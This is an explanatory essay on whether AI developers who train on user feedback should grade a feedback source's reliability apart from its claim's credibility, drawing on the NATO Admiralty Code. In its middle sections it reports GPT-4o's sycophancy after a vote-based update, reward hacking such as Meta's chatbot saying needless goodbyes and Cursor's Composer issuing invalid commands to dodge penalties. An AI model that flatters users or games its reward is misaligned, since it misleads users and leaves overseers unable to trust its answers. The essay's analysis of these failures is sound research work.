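# Grading who reports apart from what is reported when AI systems learn from user feedback

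## How do AI systems learn from their users' feedback?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep changing after their initial training, partly because of feedback from users. Users vote answers up or down, pick the better of two answers, correct mistakes during a chat and report errors. Developers turn some of this feedback into training data, and some is stored as notes about the user. The feedback is plentiful and costs little to collect, but it comes from people the developers don't know.

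Suppose an assistant tells a user that a healthy adult may take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and the user presses thumbs-down and writes that the dose is wrong. The user could be a hospital pharmacist, someone who misremembers a label, or someone who sends the same complaint from twenty accounts. A developer can judge how likely the complaint is to be true without knowing anything about the user, by checking a drug reference. The user's reliability and the truth of the complaint can differ, since a pharmacist with an excellent record can make a mistake and an anonymous user with no record can be right.

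The *source* of a piece of feedback is the person or account that gives it, and the *claim* is what the feedback asserts. *Source reliability* is how often a source's claims of a given kind turn out to be right. The kind matters because the pharmacist, for example, may be no better than anyone else at finding bugs in code. *Claim credibility* is how probable a claim is given everything known apart from who made it. NATO intelligence services grade the two separately under the Admiralty Code, with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Should developers who train AI systems on feedback, and assistants that receive it in conversation, also grade them separately?

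### Comparisons and the reward model

The best-known way AI systems learn from feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, then learns to imitate good answers that people have written for it. Writing these answers is slow, and some qualities, such as tone, have no single correct version. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers show raters two answers to the same question and record which one they choose. A rater is anyone whose judgements become training labels. Many are paid annotators, but ordinary users can be raters too. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which a user occasionally gets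 two answers to one question and clicks on the better one.

The recorded choices train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A choice that had a 12% chance under the current scores shifts them about seven times as much as one that had an 88% chance.

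Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and no score marks the point above which answers are true. If both answers state a wrong dose, the rater still picks one, and that one gets the higher score.

The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. The reward model imitates its raters' judgement imperfectly, and without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that exploit its errors.

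### Training directly on pairs and on single votes

Preference training is the general name for any method that adjusts a model towards answers people rated higher, and it can do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF, a high score with a penalty for drifting, and solves for the best possible assistant. In that solution the score of an answer y to a question x is

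$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π is the probability that the trained assistant gives the answer, π_ref the probability before this training, and β the strength of the penalty. The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the question alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same question. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer can adjust the assistant itself until the recorded choices become probable.

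The cancelling requires two answers, but a thumbs-down rates only one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this limitation motivated Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, the method that *KTO* (2024) introduced. The method compares each answer with a running baseline instead of a second answer. An up vote makes the model more likely to give that answer and a down vote makes it less likely, but an up vote has less effect once the answer is already likely. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people feel losses more strongly than gains. Developers can accordingly give down votes more weight, although the guide's default weights are equal.

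When a user votes on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The vote, however, applies to the whole answer. If the paracetamol answer also included a correct warning about liver damage, training on the thumbs-down alone, without the written complaint, would make the warning less likely as well as the dose.

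### Corrections in words, and memory

A written complaint can influence the next reply, because an assistant generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. To measure how much this helps, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took real conversations in which a user had complained and had two models revise the faulty answer, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a third model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only loosely with a human check. A revision that adopted a user's mistaken correction, such as a wrong dose, would presumably count as resolved. Firmer evidence comes from a parallel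 experiment in which the researchers planted errors in good answers, so that the complaints pointed at real faults. The rates rose from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one, so a true correction clearly helps, especially with a weaker model.

The improvement normally ends with the conversation. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a model does not retain the adjustment once it can no longer see the feedback, so the next person who asks about paracetamol gets the old answer.

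Further training can make a correction last. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare how probable the model finds each token (a word or piece of a word) of its original answer with and without the user's follow-up message, which is supplied as though it had come before the answer. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the message makes less likely and raises the others. In their example, a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet and objects to getting a full sentence, and the words after YES become less probable. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 logged conversations, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, with small gains on the other tests. The method does not separately check whether the user was right. How much a false correction would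 change the model depends on how readily the model already accepts that correction in conversation.

An assistant with memory can keep a user's correction without any training, by storing notes outside the model and reading them back in that user's later chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name in one file, after which every later conversation has it right. A false note mostly harms the person who supplied it. However, memory is not completely separate from training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that for personal accounts, the company may also use remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

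### Facts, quality and taste

Suppose the paracetamol user had written a longer comment, saying that the dose is wrong, the explanation is muddled, and a table would be nicer. The complaint about the dose is a factual claim, which is true or false whatever the user thinks. Calling the explanation muddled is a judgement of quality. People can make such judgements well or badly and can give reasons for them, though their standards differ. Wanting a table is a personal preference.

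The user has the last word on the table, because the question is what the user wants. The user's wishes don't settle the question about the dose, so that complaint is worth only as much as the knowledge behind it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this as a difference between authority and evidence. A judgement with authority gives developers a reason to act because of who made it, whereas a judgement offered as evidence counts only so far as it tracks a fact independent of the rater. The rater therefore needs credentials for the second kind, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge. Coyne adds that a lone rater has no authority over how a system treats everyone else, which would take a representative group and developers who agree to be bound by its judgement. The user's authority over tables therefore covers only the answers that user receives.

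In an experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small model worked through customer-service tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that customers seemed to approve of. The customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they could not tell whether the agent had done the job. Although a separate model read their reactions correctly, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures that the customers had thanked the agent for. The customers were simulated and the models were tiny by current standards, so the figure may not carry over to other systems. The underlying problem should, because a user's reaction cannot contain information that the user never had.

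Judgements of quality are harder to classify. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, so raters who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. They also doubt that every rating reflects a settled view. In their analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This complicates judgements of taste too, because a user may be the authority on a preference and still have made it up on the spot.

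Training data usually mixes judgments of fact with matters of taste. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater chose Ramaphosa. The dataset records this as a preference, in the same format as a choice between two poems. Reward models seem to learn factual correctness much better than taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites 95% accuracy on a benchmark that emphasises factual errors, safety violations and ignored instructions. By contrast, a common type of reward model scored 52.7%, barely better than chance, on 1,800 pairs of texts from which the researchers had removed differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length.

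Some researchers now sort feedback before training on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, that complaint should not apply to everyone. The model classified 47.9% of complaints as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. Li and colleagues split each message into parts. A part changes the model's default behaviour if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it. An optional refinement applies only under suitable conditions, and anything irrelevant, ambiguous or contradictory is ignored.

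This sorting determines how widely a correction should apply, not whether it is true. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a system should learn nothing from a false correction, since no valid answer could satisfy it. But the model that does the sorting can judge a correction only by what it already knows. If it is wrong about the dose, it may well sort the pharmacist's complaint wrongly too.

### What the pooled formula leaves out

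The Bradley–Terry formula has terms for the two answers being compared but none for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes every rater's choices follow the same probabilities. They warn that this can bias the scores, because real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, similarly notes that the standard objective pools everyone's choices and drops the index that identifies which annotator made each one. The pharmacist's considered choice and a hurried stranger's guess therefore count equally. The formula also has no term for the information in a drug reference, so claim credibility affects the scores only through what the raters happen to know.

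When raters disagree about two answers, *KTO* derives an update that, with equal weights on up and down votes, favours the majority's choice and contains the factor 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share. This factor is 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 1 for a unanimous vote, regardless of who the raters are.

Developers may remove the link between a vote and the user who cast it before training begins. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation around a vote for up to five years, but detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes it hard to discover that one account's medical corrections have been right nine times out of ten. Developers can test hired annotators with questions that have known answers, but Cai and Li think this is unsuitable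 for users, who bring their own questions. Users may be the best judges of answers to those questions, but they have no particular reason to judge carefully. Developers still train on their votes, as OpenAI did before it withdrew a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

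## What has gone wrong when user reactions were used as a training signal?

OpenAI finished rolling out that GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this made its answers less honest or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone asked in jest about opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

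### How votes tipped the balance in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

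This can happen without any vote changing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on votes, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If votes carry a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they carry half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Once votes carry more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more likely.

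OpenAI offers its explanation tentatively and says that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, give a simpler explanation, which is that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account compares the update with and without the vote signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem.

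OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people preferred the update and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the update felt off. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up votes that had gone into training, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattery would do well on it.

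After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results were good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Whether that would help depends on how satisfaction is measured. The flattering version had already scored better on how often users returned each day, so a measure based on return visits would probably have favoured it again.

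The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 Hungarian news article from PCWPlus, reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early measurements of real use.

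### Would grading the voters have helped?

The mistake was to treat users' votes for flattering answers as evidence that the answers were good. Neither account suggests that these users were dishonest or careless. They liked the answers and said so, and they were the authority on what they liked.

If OpenAI had graded each user's reliability using questions with known answers, a typical user might have picked the accurate answer 90% of the time when both answers were equally polite, but only 40% of the time when the wrong one was flattering. If one test question in ten involved flattery, that user would have scored 85% overall and looked reliable. As training made flattering answers more common, more of the user's votes would have concerned the cases they judged badly, but their grade would still have reflected the old mix of questions.

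The developer could instead grade users separately on questions that involve flattery, since a user's reliability depends on the kind of claim. But if nearly everyone scores 40% on these questions, the grades don't identify anyone to trust. Votes on such questions are then poor evidence whoever casts them, so the developer has reason to check the answers another way.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this either. Suppose each vote is the sum of the answer's quality, a bias b that all users share, and an individual error. If the votes are independent, the average individual error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes. With 10,000 votes, it is typically a hundredth of its size for a single vote, but b doesn't shrink. Giving more weight to users who agree with the majority would increase the bias, because it would reduce the influence of the few who dislike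 flattery.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a shared bias from two reward models at OpenAI. One had learned from people similar to ChatGPT's users, the other from experts who knew the company's policies better. The researchers trained a language model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, and rewarded it when a second model using a rubric chose the same answers as the reward model. The rubrics for the first reward model favoured answers that accepted the user's premise, sounded confident and confirmed the user's view. They also gave high marks for concrete output, even if it contained "minor inaccuracies". The rubrics for the expert-trained model gave more weight to accuracy and favoured asking a pointed question over guessing.

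Rubrics fitted to the ordinary users' reward model reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. If so, the smoothing did not remove the preference for confident agreement, as one would expect of a bias that users share.

The experts complicate the case against grading people, because a developer who gave their votes more weight would presumably have got a less flattering assistant. Knowing what kind of person is voting can therefore help. However, the two groups saw different questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference between their votes. The experts also knew what standard OpenAI wanted applied, so trusting them partly means checking answers against that standard.

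### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test, in which three versions of its Meta AI chatbot differed only in how much weight training gave to users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message, because they wanted a signal that was clearly positive, plentiful and linked to lasting satisfaction. Among new users, a rate of Love reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

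Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. A small reward model learned to predict which messages would get one from a million examples, in which the share with hearts had been raised to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts in live tests. Yet the same model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so predicting how people will react evidently requires little knowledge of whether an answer is true.

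Han and colleagues then trained the three versions and showed each to users on at least a million prompts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

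The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 19%. The most heavily trained version's helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the helpfulness raters would choose the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe this loss as 16%, but percentages mean little here because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary.

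Training on hearts made the tone more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained this way asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. The more heavily trained one sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one when a pleasant chat is ending. Training had reinforced an easy way to raise the score, a failure known as reward hacking.

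The goodbyes also show why reactions are hard to interpret. A heart requires two things:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{liked}) \times P(\text{reacts} \mid \text{liked})$$

Suppose 80% of users like a useful answer in the middle of a task, but only one in a thousand of those users reacts to it. Suppose 50% like a farewell, and four in a thousand of those react. The farewell then gets two and a half times as many hearts, although fewer people like it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general problem with clicks, copies and other reactions that users give in passing. Answers differ in how likely they are to draw a reaction, and silence is not a clear sign of dislike. Meta's reward model treated every message without a heart as a negative example. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that estimates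 these hidden differences, and they report that it produces more accurate reward models.

A record of each user's reliability would not have prevented the goodbyes, because users meant the hearts they gave. It might have helped with what Han and colleagues call adversarial feedback, for instance from accounts that consistently reward harmful answers, although people can game such records. It would have helped less with refusals. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to entirely appropriate refusals, since users in general tend not to react warmly to being refused.

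Checking the content of the feedback was also difficult. The researchers tried to use a lightweight safety classifier to filter out the examples that taught the reward model to give low scores to proper refusals, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. That should still reward a farewell at the natural end of a chat, but not one in reply to gibberish.

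### Four biases in social chat

Another Meta team studied user reactions in a product largely meant to please people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward model learned from comparisons by trained annotators. They also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They concluded that these predictors were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and described four biases.

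The first problem is delayed feedback. Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the full answer that follows, so a predictor trained on these reactions favours long answers over the questions that made them possible. The second is flattery at the end of a chat, where thumbs-up votes cluster around phrases such as "have a good night". Third, the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well by recognising the use without judging the reply. Finally, satisfaction or annoyance from earlier in the conversation carries over, and the predictor gives it more weight than the quality of the latest message.

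Grading individual users would do little about any of these problems. It could correct for a person who gives everything a thumbs-up, but the same honest person may react differently at the end of a chat than in the middle, or during a romantic story than when asking for a picture. The developer needs to know when and where the reaction occurred. For example, to judge a clarifying question fairly, the developer has to check whether it led to a better answer.

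Nie and colleagues' decision to limit the use of reactions also followed the failure of their twelfth version. In a week-long A/B test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%, while the average share of users who were active barely changed. The reward model had scored the new version's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. The training had overfitted, meaning that it exploited peculiarities of the reward model instead of improving the replies. This reward model had learned from annotators' carefully collected judgements, so the failure is little evidence about user reactions in particular, but it shows that hard optimisation can make such a reward model unreliable too.

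The team responded with a rule that such win rates should stay below 65%, and says later versions followed it. But its own results show a win rate of 68.1% for the fourteenth version, which did very well with users. The gap between the two sets of conversations looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for the failed version and 11 for the successful one.

Nie and colleagues used only two of the five predictors, for continued chats and thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate replies. A model writes several replies to the same message, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits the damage because the predictors can only affect which of the replies a model already produces is selected. It doesn't remove the biases, since a warm goodbye among the candidates would still get an inflated score. Repeated selection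 can also undo the protection. Han and colleagues had likewise selected the best of four candidates at each step, and about 10,000 steps of this produced the needless goodbyes.

### Failures that no user caused

Some faults come entirely from how developers turn behaviour into rewards. The coding tool Cursor has trained its Composer model on live user responses, with a new version as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer has to issue commands, such as one to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky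 edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs-up predictor was instead biased against clarifying questions, so neither system measured whether a question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to hide, because people trying to get work done complain when the tool fails them. The argument is plausible for code, which users can run. It is less reassuring for flattery, which people may enjoy without noticing a fault, or for a medical dose they can't check.

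Checking the claim looks like the better remedy for most of these failures, but the check must be accurate enough. Developers often ask another language model to judge which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when a model fixed a fault only because it had seen a user's complaint, these judges frequently preferred the uncorrected answer. A developer who relied on such judges could discard the corrections that only users can supply.

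## How does intelligence doctrine grade sources and reports, and does it work in practice?

Like developers who train AI systems on user feedback, intelligence officers receive reports from people whose reliability varies widely, and they often can't verify a report when it arrives. During the Second World War, the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, developed a system for grading reports. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the Admiralty wanted uniform reports because officers had to compare accounts of the same observation that often arrived weeks or months apart. The system became known as the Admiralty Code, and NATO and the US Army later adopted it.

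### The two scales

*A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012) gives NATO's definitions of the letters and numbers, which are shortened here.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: a separate source has certainly reported the same thing |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but may not be independent |
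| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: lacks confirmation, but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: has let officers down more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or clashes strongly with known behaviour |
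| F | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

Any letter can go with any number, so there are 36 possible codes. F and 6 mean that the source or the report can't be judged, not that it is the worst of its kind. An officer gives an F to a source with no known record, who may turn out to be excellent. Nearly everyone who presses thumbs-down on an AI assistant's answer would start as an F, including the hospital pharmacist who knows the right dose of paracetamol. A developer who treated F as worse than E would trust a newcomer less than someone with a long record of being wrong.

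The letter grades source reliability, except that a single letter covers all the subjects a source reports on. The number matches claim credibility less closely, because its top grade depends on whether someone else has reported the same thing. The US Army calls the number scale "accuracy", meaning how likely the reported fact is to be true, not how faithfully it was passed on.

NATO requires officers to grade the source and the information independently. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* (pangearesearch) explains that a letter grade reflects the source's history and a number reflects the report at hand. If officers matched the number to the letter, they would grade a reliable source's error A1 and an unreliable source's true warning E5, and readers couldn't tell that nobody had examined the content.

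### From a report to its code

Suppose a clerk in a harbour office has sent naval intelligence 40 reports over two years, and 37 of them proved right. The clerk now reports that two submarines left port on Tuesday night. The officer handling the message first checks the clerk's record, which is good but not perfect, and grades the clerk B.

Then the officer sets aside the clerk's reliability and compares the message with everything else known about the submarines. The submarines have left at night before and nothing contradicts the report, but nobody else has mentioned a departure. The officer therefore grades the message 3, and the report goes out as B3.

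On Thursday a ship's cook reports the same departure. If the officer can establish that the cook watched the submarines leave, the clerk's report becomes B1. If the cook may have heard the story from the clerk, the clerk's report can rise to B2 at most, and only if the reports together make the departure likely. That condition is a little stricter than pangearesearch's description of a 2 as information that is consistent with other reporting but not independently confirmed. Under NATO's definitions, information that merely fits what is already known gets a 3.

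Now suppose aerial photographs from Wednesday morning show both submarines still at their berths. The report drops to B5, but the clerk remains a B, since 37 right out of 41 is still a good record. The main attraction of the system is that the officer can judge this message probably false and still use the clerk's next one.

British police use a simpler variant, 3x5x2, which has three grades for the source (reliable, untested and not reliable), five for the information and two for how widely officers may share it. The information grades mostly record how the source came to know something, for example at first hand or from someone else, and one of them marks information that officers suspect is false. The Admiralty Code does not separate first-hand from second-hand knowledge, although a clerk who saw the submarines leave deserves more belief than one who only heard about it.

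The officer in the example knows who the clerk is, has two years of results to consult, and has time to look for other evidence. These conditions are harder to meet when information comes from the public. García Lozano, Franke and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Veracity Assessment of Open Source Information*, consider it infeasible for analysts to keep grading openly available material by hand, because there is too much of it, it arrives too fast and it is too varied. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users has the same problem, but it could have software do the grading.

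### How officers graded in practice

Even soldiers with far fewer reports to grade struggled to use the scales. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone accounted for 74%.

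A grade that three-quarters of all reports share doesn't help much in choosing between them. The design of the exercise may partly explain why so many reports got the same grade. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, mention that the scenarios for such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages. Officers who mostly saw ordinary messages from ordinary sources may have had good reason to write B2 most of the time.

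Some of the matching would also occur by chance, since most sources got a B and most reports a 2. But chance can't explain all of it. With only 13% of reports given mismatched grades, unrelated letters and numbers would have left at most about 65% of reports rated B2. Officers could have been copying one grade from the other.

It could also mean that they were grading correctly. Suppose reliable sources are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 40% of the time. An officer who checks every report perfectly, without knowing who sent it, will give high marks to 90% of the reliable sources' reports and only 40% of the others'. So the two grades can be strongly correlated even if the person assigning one has never seen the other. If they were unrelated, a source's record would not help predict whether its next report was true, and there would be no reason to keep the letter grade for sources.

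Testing whether officers copy the source's grade onto the report would require comparing their report grades with those of officers who could not see the source. Samet's summary of the work by Baker and his colleagues mentions no such test. An officer has to keep the two judgments apart by an effort of will, but a developer could separate them by giving the software that checks a complaint only its text, without the account's history.

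Samet also describes a follow-up by Baker and Mace, which compared student officers' grades with their instructors' answers. The students' letter grades for sources differed from the instructors' about 15% of the time, and their number grades for content differed 49% of the time. This is not surprising, because grading a source means looking up its record, whereas grading content means comparing it with everything else known about the subject. The instructors' answers were only a standard of good practice, so the study can't show whether the students' grades were worse at predicting which reports were true.

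The Army tried to make grading easier with two flow charts, which Ringel and colleagues describe. Each led the officer through yes-or-no questions to the right grade. One followed the Army manual, and the other included suggestions from staff at an intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Neither made officers faster or more accurate. The researchers concluded that an intelligence officer on a commander's staff did not have time to make the two ratings, even with a flow chart.

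### What the codes meant to readers

Grades are useful only if the people who read them understand what they mean. Samet gave a series of written tasks to 37 US Army captains who had almost finished a course for intelligence officers, and repeated most of the tasks two weeks later. Another 12 captains completed both sessions, but he excluded them because their answers were incoherent, so the results probably overstate how easy the scales were to understand. Even so, the captains scored only 64% on average when they filled in missing words from the official definitions, and those who had used the scales before averaged 71%.

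In one task, the captains had to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and estimate the missing grade from the other. Ten of the 37 gave all six possible grades the same probability, whatever the remaining grade was. The others expected the grades to match, so if they knew the source was a C, they thought a 3 most likely. Samet therefore reports that about a quarter of the captains treated the two scales as independent, as the Army manual required.

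This seems too strict a reading of the manual. An officer can grade the two separately, as instructed, and still expect good sources to send better reports. The 27 captains who expected a match were making a sensible prediction, and the ten who didn't were in effect assuming that a source's record is worthless. The answers to a later question are better evidence of a problem. Samet asked the captains whether they could truly judge the source and the information independently, and 24 said no and 13 said yes.

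In another task, the captains read that their camp would be attacked the next day, and estimated the probability of an attack for each combination of grades. Some of their average estimates follow.

| | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| Information 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| Information 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The captains gave much more weight to the number than to the letter. They thought an attack was twice as likely given an E1 report as given an A5 report, and one step down the number scale had about the same effect as two steps down the letter scale. When they had to choose between a report with the better letter and one with the better number, they chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When asked which grade they would keep if they could have only one, 35 of the 37 chose the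 number.

The letter added especially little in the most common case. On average, the captains put the probability of an attack at 79% when they knew only that the information was rated 2, and at 81% when they also knew that the source was rated B. They may have assumed that whoever assigned the 2 had already taken the source into account. If so, they were treating the number as a rating of the whole report, which contradicts the doctrine but may match how officers actually used the number.

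The captains agreed closely on which codes were better than others, but not on what any of them meant in absolute terms. "Fairly reliable" meant 40% to one captain and 80% to another, and the range for "possibly true" was equally wide. An officer deciding whether to evacuate a camp needs to know how likely an attack is, and a ranking of the reports doesn't show that.

### Later tests with working analysts

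More recent experiments suggest that the number does not always dominate. In one, 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain, saw codes without any report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The same researchers then gave the task to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, few of whom knew the scales.

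The analysts thought E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but the difference disappeared in the less extreme comparisons of C1 with A3 and E3 with C5. The public's answers showed no clear difference in any of the three comparisons. Samet's captains, by contrast, put E1 at 75% and A5 at 38%.

The captains may have focused on the information rather than its source because they had a concrete event to think about. They also read that grade 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", whereas the analysts saw the newer label "completely credible". The newer label sounds more like someone's opinion than "confirmed" does, so a reader might well discount it when the source is poor. Neither explanation has direct support, but if either is right, the influence of the two grades depends on how a system presents them.

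The wording of the question mattered too. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, analysts gave higher marks to the code with the better source in all three comparisons. The public did the same in two of the three. Developers who ask raters whether an answer is "trustworthy" may therefore get a judgement of its apparent source.

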